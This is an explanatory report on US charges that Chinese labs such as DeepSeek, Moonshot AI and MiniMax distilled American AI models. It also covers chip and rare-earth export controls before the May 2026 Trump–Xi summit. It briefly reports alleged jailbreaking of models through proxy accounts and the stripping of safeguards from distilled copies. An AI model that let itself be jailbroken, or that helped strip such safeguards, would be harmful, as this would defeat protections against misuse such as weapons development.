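# The AI distillation dispute and the May 2026 Trump–Xi summit in Beijing

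## What distillation is and what US companies accused Chinese labs of

On 23 April 2026 the White House accused entities based mainly in China of copying American artificial intelligence (AI) models on an industrial scale. The accusation was part of the same contest over AI as the US limits on chip sales to China, and it came three weeks before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 and 15 May.

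Distillation means training one AI model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"), usually to get similar abilities at lower cost. American companies had been accusing Chinese labs of distillation for more than a year before the White House took up the charge. They first accused DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, and by February 2026 had also accused two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

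### How distillation works

A developer starts with prompts, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions about a set of data. The developer sends them to the teacher, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets business customers connect their own software to a commercial model. The prompts largely determine what the student can learn. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert writes that getting the prompts is often the hardest part. Lambert helped build Olmo 3, an open model whose makers also used distillation.

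The developer collects the teacher's answers and discards many of them, because a student copies mistakes as readily as correct steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of filtering. R1 is DeepSeek's reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it gives an answer. To build a training set from an early version of R1, the team sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. They also discarded working that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs.

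Then the student trains on what is left. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training changes the model's parameters until the teacher's answers become likely. In symbols, the developer looks for the parameters that minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

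Here $N$ is the number of prompt-answer pairs, $x_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, and $y_i$ is the teacher's answer to it, which is $T_i$ tokens long. The $t$-th token of that answer is $y_{i,t}$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the tokens before it. The student's parameters are $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives to a token. The inner sum is the log-probability of the whole answer given the prompt, and the minus sign makes the loss smaller when the answer is more likely. A teacher's token adds about 0.1 to the negated sum if the student gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the student gives it a probability of 0.1. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something else.

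This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a model instead of by people. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean published a more exact technique as "knowledge distillation", in which the student model learned to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, including the probabilities of answers the teacher did not give. Customers of a commercial API cannot do this, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, because the API does not expose the necessary information. They train on the text it returns instead.

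Even the text that customers get is incomplete, because American companies generally hide their models' chains of reasoning. Fear of distillation is probably one reason they do this. Lambert thinks that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

A teacher can also work as a grader. The student writes answers, the teacher scores them, and the developer uses the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error form of training that strengthens whatever earns a high score. In February 2026, Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters reported on OpenAI's complaint and described only this procedure as distillation. Because the word covers two different procedures, someone who accuses a lab of distillation could mean either.

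### What distillation does not take, and when companies allow it

Distillation differs from stealing a model. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building a model, but it doesn't produce a copy of the original model's weights, and the developer still needs a base model, chips and engineers for the remaining phases. A thief who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a model's parameters, has the whole model without the team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. For a leading model, the weights probably fill a file of several terabytes. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, called these files the crown jewels of the companies that make frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate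 Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026).

Much distillation is routine and permitted. Google makes its light Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger Gemini models. Academics distil commercial models for research, and the companies mostly regard this as legitimate as long as nobody builds a competing product. DeepSeek published small models made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. Qwen and Llama are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

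The accused labs allegedly committed, first of all, a breach of contract. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to train rival models, and Toner describes the alleged conduct as a violation of their terms of service. She adds that distillation might also count as improper acquisition of trade secrets if it let a competitor recreate a company's training data, though that is far from settled law. American academics and makers of open models were already worried about the ban in 2022 and 2023, according to Interconnects, but the worry faded after no company acted against the smaller builders. The accusers call the practice "theft", while the US government now uses the phrase "adversarial distillation" for distillation done at scale, without permission and through concealed access.

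### The charge against DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and American technology shares fell sharply. On 28 January David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models." *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (O'Brien and Chan, 2025), an Associated Press article, reported that neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence, and Fortune (2025) also found that Sacks gave no detail. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft opened an investigation. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, says both companies claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT.

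The charge mattered commercially because R1 had been so cheap to train. The training cost was the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. If DeepSeek had trained its models partly on a rival's answers, those figures would be weaker evidence of Chinese engineering skill.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They write in the appendix that they trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly, but they deny deliberately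 adding OpenAI-generated text during the last phase of pretraining.

Two outside researchers found the reply credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be fully sure that R1 was not trained on OpenAI examples, but he told Scientific American that other labs' replications suggest DeepSeek's recipe is probably good enough to work without them. The denial is still fairly narrow, because it covers only reasoning examples and deliberate use in pretraining, and it dates from 2025, so it does not address allegations about the company's later conduct. DeepSeek also did not publish the training data.

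In written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. That claim goes beyond the public evidence, which consists of assertions by OpenAI, Microsoft and Sacks on one side and DeepSeek's account of its training on the other.

### The letters and reports of February 2026

OpenAI wrote to the same committee on 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026), the company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs to train its next model. OpenAI said an internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests. It also alleged that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and described networks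 of unauthorised resellers. It traced most such activity to China and occasionally some to Russia. The Bloomberg report gives no number of accounts or requests, so the scale of the alleged activity is unclear from it. DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately reply to Bloomberg, according to NDTV. The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, called the matter part of a Communist Party playbook to "steal, copy, and kill."

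Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly used commercial resellers that spread traffic over many accounts. Google also published material on distillation attempts that month, but Toner judged Anthropic's report the most detailed of the three.

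Anthropic described a different pattern for each lab. It said DeepSeek sought Claude's reasoning on a range of tasks and used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would reveal steps that American companies normally hide. Others asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, and Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Moonshot targeted coding, data analysis, computer vision and the skills of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. MiniMax focused on coding agents and tool use.

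Anthropic said it had tied each campaign to its lab "with high confidence", using network addresses, the data attached to requests and, in some cases, matching observations by industry partners. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax case is the most telling. Anthropic found that campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which a casual customer would be unlikely to do.

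However, outsiders cannot check the underlying logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells the product at issue and has long supported export controls on chips. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also warned that distilled models tend to lose the original models' safeguards against uses such as weapons development. This is plausible because a distilled model learns only from the answers its developer collected, and a developer who wants coding skill has little reason to collect refusals. Neither company's warning included a measurement of how often this happens.

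### What the numbers amount to

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, but usage varied widely. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than a thousand, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged more than 3,400 per account. An account with 670 exchanges may not look suspicious on its own, so Anthropic emphasized coordination, meaning near-identical prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts and targeted the same narrow skill.

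Anthropic did not publish a token count, so any total depends on an assumed length. One reasonable basis for that assumption is the set of samples DeepSeek used to make its small models. The set contains 804,745 samples, which Guo and colleagues round to 800,000. They average 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. The table applies that average to Anthropic's counts.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 5,355 per exchange | Exchanges as a multiple of DeepSeek's 804,745 samples |
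|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.8 billion | 0.19 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 18 billion | 4.2 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 70 billion | 16 |
| All three | over 16.5 million | 89 billion | 21 |

Lambert, writing in Interconnects, assumed longer exchanges of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek, which gets the most press coverage, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges.

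DeepSeek pretrained the base model under R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. A set of 89 billion tokens would equal 0.6% of that, and even Lambert's upper figure would be under 3%. The effect could still be proportionally larger, because most distilled text is used in post-training. Pretraining teaches a model language and facts from a huge amount of ordinary text, and post-training then teaches it particular skills with far less data. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set held 20 billion tokens, so 89 billion would be large by that standard.

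DeepSeek's own experiment shows that a model can learn a lot from a small distillation set. The set contained 4.3 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the number used in the pretraining run. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on this set, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition on the first attempt. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps without a teacher, and it solved 47.0%. The distilled model scored higher on every benchmark in that comparison and took much less computation to train.

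The experiment is not directly comparable to the alleged distillation. DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use its full reasoning. Its students had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, while the base model under R1 has 671 billion, and a weak student probably gains more from a strong teacher than a lab's flagship does. Guo and colleagues expected that progress beyond the existing limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. An exchange is also not the same as a training sample, because some exchanges produced grades and the developers will have filtered out others. Anthropic did not define the unit.

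### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

Anthropic went well beyond its count when it wrote that the Chinese labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It offered no comparison to show how large that part was. Measuring it would require training the same model twice, once with the teacher model's answers and once without, and only the accused labs have the data to do that.

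Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for putting the labs under trade restrictions and, if necessary, sanctions, but concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one lab's development. It also acknowledges that the debate has so far rested on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted. Another Just Security article asserts that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". That may well be right, but it could be true whether distillation contributed a little or a lot.

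Toner told the Senate that there was strong evidence of distillation but no clear public evidence of how much it had helped Chinese developers. Toner thought the scale of the campaigns suggested at least some benefit, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind. Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative", and there are other illicit ways to acquire technology. In January 2026, for example, a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. A lab that advances quickly may be drawing on several of these sources at once, and its finished model does not show how much each contributed.

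In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that Chinese progress would not stop or slow substantially without access to American models. Beren accepts that a frontier model's outputs can efficiently give a student model a start in reasoning, especially when the developer adds them before the final stages of training, but argues that they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress.

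Lambert reached a similar view after looking at each lab. He wrote in Interconnects that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were very likely the work of a small team and would have a negligible effect on its next model, while the Moonshot and MiniMax volumes could meaningfully improve post-training. But more data from a better teacher model does not reliably improve the student, and researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs made the student worse. Lambert also could not tell how much the labs had taken from Claude without being detected or how much they had taken from other American models, so Anthropic's figures are closer to a minimum than a total.

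Lambert's main argument is that in reinforcement learning a model has to produce its own attempts and learn from the results, so another model's text cannot replace them. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power. As labs get more of a model's final ability from this stage, copied answers explain a smaller share of it. Lambert repeated the point later in 2026 and expected the trend to continue. He thought distillation would remain most useful when a lab enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics, and needs a first set of worked answers. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which he also traced to this kind of fine-tuning. This is decent evidence that they were trained on Claude's text, but it doesn't show how much ability they gained from it.

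The answer probably differs by company. Interconnected, a blog, argues that not every Chinese lab needs distillation, and that losing it would be a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Going by Anthropic's figures, MiniMax would have the most to lose and DeepSeek rather little, but DeepSeek's position is less certain than the table suggests because OpenAI's complaint gave no figures.

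Every party to this argument connects distillation to chips. FDD describes it as a way around American export controls, the rules that require a government licence for certain sales abroad. Anthropic concludes that the controls are more necessary than ever, because distilling at scale also takes advanced chips. Lambert argues that a lab with money but too few chips can get more computing power by buying answers from an API, which is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. He doubts that any company can fully prevent this while it sells access to its best models, and he expects that limits on chip sales would have much more effect.

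## Chips, rare earths and the truce behind the Beijing visit

Before the summit, each government could withhold goods that the other country's industry needed. The United States required licences to export advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines. China required licences to export many of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets and electronic parts, and other minerals such as gallium, germanium and graphite. Both governments tightened their controls sharply in the autumn of 2025 and then agreed to a one-year pause, which was about half over when Trump arrived in Beijing.

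### The Busan truce

The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations. Exports to them need a licence, which is often refused. On 29 September 2025 the department announced an "affiliates rule" that would extend these restrictions to any unlisted company at least 50% owned by organisations on the list.

China announced six sets of controls on 9 October, possibly in response, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The most ambitious, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), covered goods made outside China. A foreign manufacturer would need Beijing's permission to export certain products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The notice covered chip and AI equipment that contained rare-earth magnets or sputtering targets, the source material for thin films on chips. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, noted that the terms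 were similar to existing US rules, which claim authority over foreign goods containing enough American parts or technology. The ministry also signalled stricter checks on the end use of items connected with advanced chips and with AI that might have military applications.

Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and on 30 October Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. The table lists the main suspensions, from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) and Pillsbury's account of the announcements that followed.

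| Government | Suspended measure | Suspension due to end |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 |
| United States | Higher "reciprocal" tariffs on Chinese goods (a 10% rate stayed in force) | 10 November 2026 |
| United States | Measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries | 10 November 2026 |
| China | The six sets of controls of 9 October, on rare earths, battery materials and superhard materials | 10 November 2026 |
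| China | Near-ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | 27 November 2026 |

Washington also took ten percentage points off the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl. China promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years and to end its investigations of American chip companies.

China did not repeal the suspended rules, and it kept other controls in force throughout. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Pillsbury was less generous, noting that Beijing's announcements after Busan did not mention general licences for the seven medium and heavy rare earths that had required licences since April 2025. That requirement remained in force, as did a ban on selling goods with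 both civilian and military uses to the American military, so Beijing could slow some deliveries without breaking the truce.

The White House's list of American commitments includes no change to the limits on advanced chips or chipmaking tools, and nothing about AI models. Trump was free to loosen the chip limits, and his officials were free to accuse Chinese labs of copying, without breaching any published term. Either step could still sour the talks on an extension, and by mid-May the two governments had only six months left to agree on one. (China did extend its suspension of the rare-earth controls in November 2026, but only until January 2027, according to Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025).)

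### How China turned down the H20

Nvidia made the H20, a weaker AI chip for the Chinese market, to comply with earlier American limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 now needed a licence too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s (Nvidia, 2025).

The Trump administration reversed itself in mid-July. It began to license sales to approved buyers and planned to take 15% of the revenue (Fortune, 2025). On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator was concerned that someone could track H20s or switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. Within two weeks Bloomberg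 Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work.

Few sales followed. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in November, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that H20 sales were about $50 million for the quarter and that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. The company's annual report puts total H20 revenue under the new licences at about $60 million, a little over 1% of H20 revenue in the quarter when the restriction began.

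### Trump's H200 decision and the January rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) describes the H200 as about six times as powerful as the H20. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line, which Nvidia still could not sell to China. Nvidia told investors that Blackwell chips ran DeepSeek's R1 model at a tenth of the H200's cost per token.

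The Commerce Department put the decision into effect with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Until then, officials had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which meant they would normally refuse. Now they would judge each application individually, provided the chip fell below two technical ceilings. One was for total processing performance, a measure of calculating speed that takes account of numerical precision, and the other was for memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of memory. The exporter also had to meet several conditions:

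- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China.
- The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American order or divert factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for American users.
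- An independent laboratory based in the United States had to test samples from each shipment there before export.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, including those who rented computing power over the internet, and the exporter had to list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other places.
- Existing bans on military use and military buyers continued to apply.

The change applied only to chips sent from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials would still presume denial if a Chinese company wanted H200s for a data centre in another country.

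Trump also wanted the government to receive 25% of the revenue. American law does not permit a direct fee on exports, so the chips would have to pass through the United States on their way to China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Washington raised tariffs on chips of the same performance class alongside the new rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). This appears to be how it meant to collect its share. Some people in Beijing worried that the detour would give the Americans a chance to tamper with the chips. Chinese regulators had raised a similar fear about the H20.

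### Orders without deliveries

Beijing had begun to hold back purchases before the American rule was out. In early January, RTÉ carried a Reuters report that the government had asked companies to halt H200 orders. About a week later, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports* covered reports that customs officers had been told to block the chip, but that companies might still import it in "special circumstances". Beijing had made no official statement. When the Commerce Department released its rule on 13 January, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that even Sacks, who favoured the sales, was saying that China was "rejecting" the chip.

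Beijing's signals were mixed, though. Reuters also reported in January that China had given preliminary approval to ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the conditions were not yet settled. There were difficulties on the American side too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing on 10 February that the licence terms were very detailed and that Nvidia "must live with" them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). That month Washington licensed the sale of small amounts of H200s to specific customers. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that it had not yet earned anything from the programme and did not know whether China would let any of the chips in.

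The deal seemed to be going ahead on 17 March. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in California that the company had licences for "many customers in China", had received purchase orders and was restarting production (Axios, *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Beijing had approved many of the buyers (LexisNexis, *Chinese authorities approve Nvidia's H200 AI chip sales, source says*). But an employee of one Chinese company said Nvidia had told them they could place orders, and they did not know whether the government had given final approval.

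The buyers later told Nvidia that they could not go through with the purchases, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg in The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*. On 22 April Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee, "We have not sold them chips as of yet." He said the Chinese central government had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted to keep their investment focused on domestic industry, according to Reuters in The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*.

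Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, thought this contradicted Huang's account and asked Lutnick for figures (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026). Huang and Lutnick could both have been right, since they spoke five weeks apart and Beijing may have changed its mind in between. Huang may also have read too much into the orders. In January he had said that Nvidia would treat purchase orders as the sign of Chinese approval and did not expect a formal announcement, but orders could mislead if customers were placing them before their government had decided.

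By late April, an American licence was no longer enough to get an H200 into China. The public evidence that Beijing was blocking the chips is mostly Lutnick's testimony and anonymous accounts, and Lutnick had a reason to blame Beijing because he was testifying to senators who disliked the sales. But Beijing had discouraged purchases of the H20 the summer before, and a source told Reuters that Chinese firms had pulled back from the H200 after guidance from Beijing. The source said they did so partly because of changes on the American side, though it was unclear what had changed. Nvidia eventually shipped some of the licensed chips but had stopped by November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

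### The case for and against selling

Supporters of the sales want to keep China dependent on American chips. If Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, they have less reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic manufacturers, which then lose the income and experience they need to catch up. The US Treasury would also earn its 25%. Huang argues that controls shut American firms out of a huge market and speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. He has estimated that AI in China would be a $50 billion market in 2026. Nvidia once held about 95% of the country's market for advanced chips, but by May he was saying that its share of AI accelerators there had effectively fallen to zero.

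Opponents reply that Chinese AI developers' greatest shortage is computing power, which the United States would be supplying. Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee, wrote to Lutnick in December 2025 about China receiving "potentially millions of chips that are generations beyond its domestic capabilities" and asked to see the analysis behind Trump's decision (Moolenaar, 2025). Coons objected that no Chinese buyer would be safe because the Communist Party and the military have too much control over private companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that every such deal would leave American firms with fewer Nvidia chips and the United States with a smaller lead.

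The January rule was supposed to prevent the shortage McGuire describes, but it relies heavily on the exporter's own certification. Nvidia had also told investors in November that cloud companies were sold out and that its installed chips, including those of the H200's generation, were fully in use. With demand that strong, large sales to China would probably leave fewer chips for American customers. Lutnick assured the Senate that Blackwell chips were not for sale to China "under any circumstance", according to Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026). That restriction limits the damage if the opponents are right, but a chip less advanced than Blackwell can still be far better than anything a Chinese lab can buy at home.

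The disagreement depends mostly on whether imported chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. Beijing's caution is some evidence for the supporters of sales, because it suggests that Chinese officials also expect imports to weaken domestic chipmakers. But a government that controls purchases can let in only the chips its own industry cannot yet match, so its AI companies would get more computing power and Huawei would keep its customers. Approving purchases only in "special circumstances", as reported, looks a lot like that policy. If Beijing follows it, the argument that sales will slow China down is much weaker.

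### Why scarce chips make distillation more valuable

Both chip limits and rules against distillation are meant to protect the American lead in AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, by Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats them as answers to parallel but distinct problems. Chip limits make it harder for China to train the most advanced models independently, while distillation draws on abilities that American companies have already paid to develop. The problems are connected because a lab can partly substitute distillation for chips, or chips for distillation.

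Suppose a lab needs a large set of worked solutions to train a model. It can have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep the correct answers, which uses its own chips. Or it can buy answers from an American model, in which case the American company's chips do that work. If $q$ is the amount of computing needed to produce one good answer, $p$ is what a unit of computing costs the lab and $a$ is the price of a bought answer, then buying is cheaper when

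$$a < p\,q$$

Export controls raise $p$ for a Chinese lab, because it has to pay more for chips, rent them abroad or divert them from other work. They don't change $a$, the price of an answer from a commercial model. In a hypothetical case where a lab can generate an answer for one cent or buy one for two, it has no reason to buy, but if a chip shortage triples its own cost, buying is cheaper. Distillation can also reduce the cost of training itself, as it did in DeepSeek's experiment with the Qwen models.

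Selling China more chips would probably not end distillation. When a lab's own model cannot solve a problem at all, $q$ is very large, and a stronger model's answer is worth buying however many chips the lab has. More chips would also let the lab train on more of those answers. The incentive to copy would probably weaken for routine data but persist for the hardest tasks, where American models are furthest ahead. An official who wants to protect the American lead can therefore favour both chip limits and action against distillation.

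### The timetable of the visit

Trump announced at Busan that he would visit China in April 2026, and the two governments planned the trip for the first week of that month. Secretary of State Marco Rubio discussed it with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, on 13 February. The governments moved the visit to May because of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. The White House gave the new dates on 25 March. China's foreign ministry confirmed them only on 11 May, two days before Trump landed in Beijing.

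Because of the delay, two developments came before the summit that would have followed it on the original schedule. In the first week of April, Huang's announcement of Chinese orders was less than three weeks old. Lutnick told the Senate on 22 April that no chips had been sold, and the White House accused China of industrial-scale copying the next day.

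## The White House memo of 23 April 2026 and Beijing's reply

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), made the accusation in memorandum NSTM-4, "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". He addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies. The Financial Times reported the story first, and the memo was on social media the same day, according to Global News' *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit* (2026).

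A House committee had approved a bill on the same subject the day before the White House made its accusation, and the day after it the State Department sent its diplomats a cable telling them to complain. By the end of that week, Washington had not penalised anyone.

### The allegations

Kratsios wrote that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running deliberate campaigns to distil American frontier models. The campaigns allegedly used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which hide who is sending the requests, and "jailbreaking", or wording prompts so that a model ignores its restrictions. Asia Times quotes the memo's key passages.

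OpenAI and Anthropic had described much the same methods in February, and the memo's number of accounts is consistent with Anthropic's count of about 24,000. Kratsios published nothing to show whether the government had its own intelligence or relied mainly on what the companies told it.

Some press coverage went further than the memo. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks to extract models, while Kratsios was writing about accounts and prompts rather than break-ins.

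Kratsios also conceded in the memo that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they let foreign companies sell much cheaper products that seem to match it on "select benchmarks". If that is right, benchmark scores make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers had recently found that the gap between the two countries' top models had "effectively closed". Kratsios was in effect telling readers to discount some of that finding, but he named no models and gave no scores, so nobody could check by how much. An inferior copy can still hurt an American company's business if it is cheap and good enough for most customers.

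Kratsios added that the campaigns allow foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the copies and to undo mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". In February, OpenAI and Anthropic had made the milder claim that distilled models tend to lose their safeguards, which can happen unintentionally. The memo contains no example of a developer deliberately removing safeguards. The phrase about neutrality may refer to censorship, since Anthropic had reported that DeepSeek used Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions in inoffensive forms.

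In the memo, Kratsios objected only to distillation that is "unauthorized" and "industrial-scale", so his complaint does not cover a company that distils its own models or has the owner's permission. The distinction mattered the next day, 24 April, when DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model with a paper describing how it had trained V4 by distillation from ten teacher models. V4 wrote its own answers first, and the teachers then corrected them. Using distillation is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing, and an accuser has to show whose model the answers came from and how the developer got them.

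The memo's harshest language was about the reputation of Chinese labs, several of which win considerable goodwill by releasing open-weight models. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, Kratsios wrote that there is "nothing innovative" about systematically copying American industry's innovations and "nothing open" about supposedly open models made that way.

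### Four commitments, and what the memo leaves out

Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four things the government undertook to do:

- tell American AI companies which foreign actors are involved and what tactics they use;
- help the companies coordinate their defences with one another;
- develop best practices with industry for spotting large-scale distillation, limiting it and repairing the damage;
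- explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

Coordination is probably the most useful of the defensive measures. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology development at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate traffic would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". A lab that spreads its requests across three American companies may look harmless to each, and the pattern would be visible only if the companies shared information.

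AI companies were reluctant to share information with one another because competitors who do so can break antitrust law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already shared some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but uncertainty about the law kept it limited, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Just Security. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote that position into law the next year. The Just Security article proposes that the two agencies issue a similar statement about distillation, which they could do without waiting for Congress. In the memo, the White House promises to "enable" coordination but does not offer such a statement.

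Kratsios promised only to "explore a range of measures" as punishment. The day before the memo came out, Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, suggested export controls, diplomatic protests and tailored technology restrictions as possible responses, according to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026). The memo doesn't commit the government to any of these, and it sets no penalty or deadline for choosing one.

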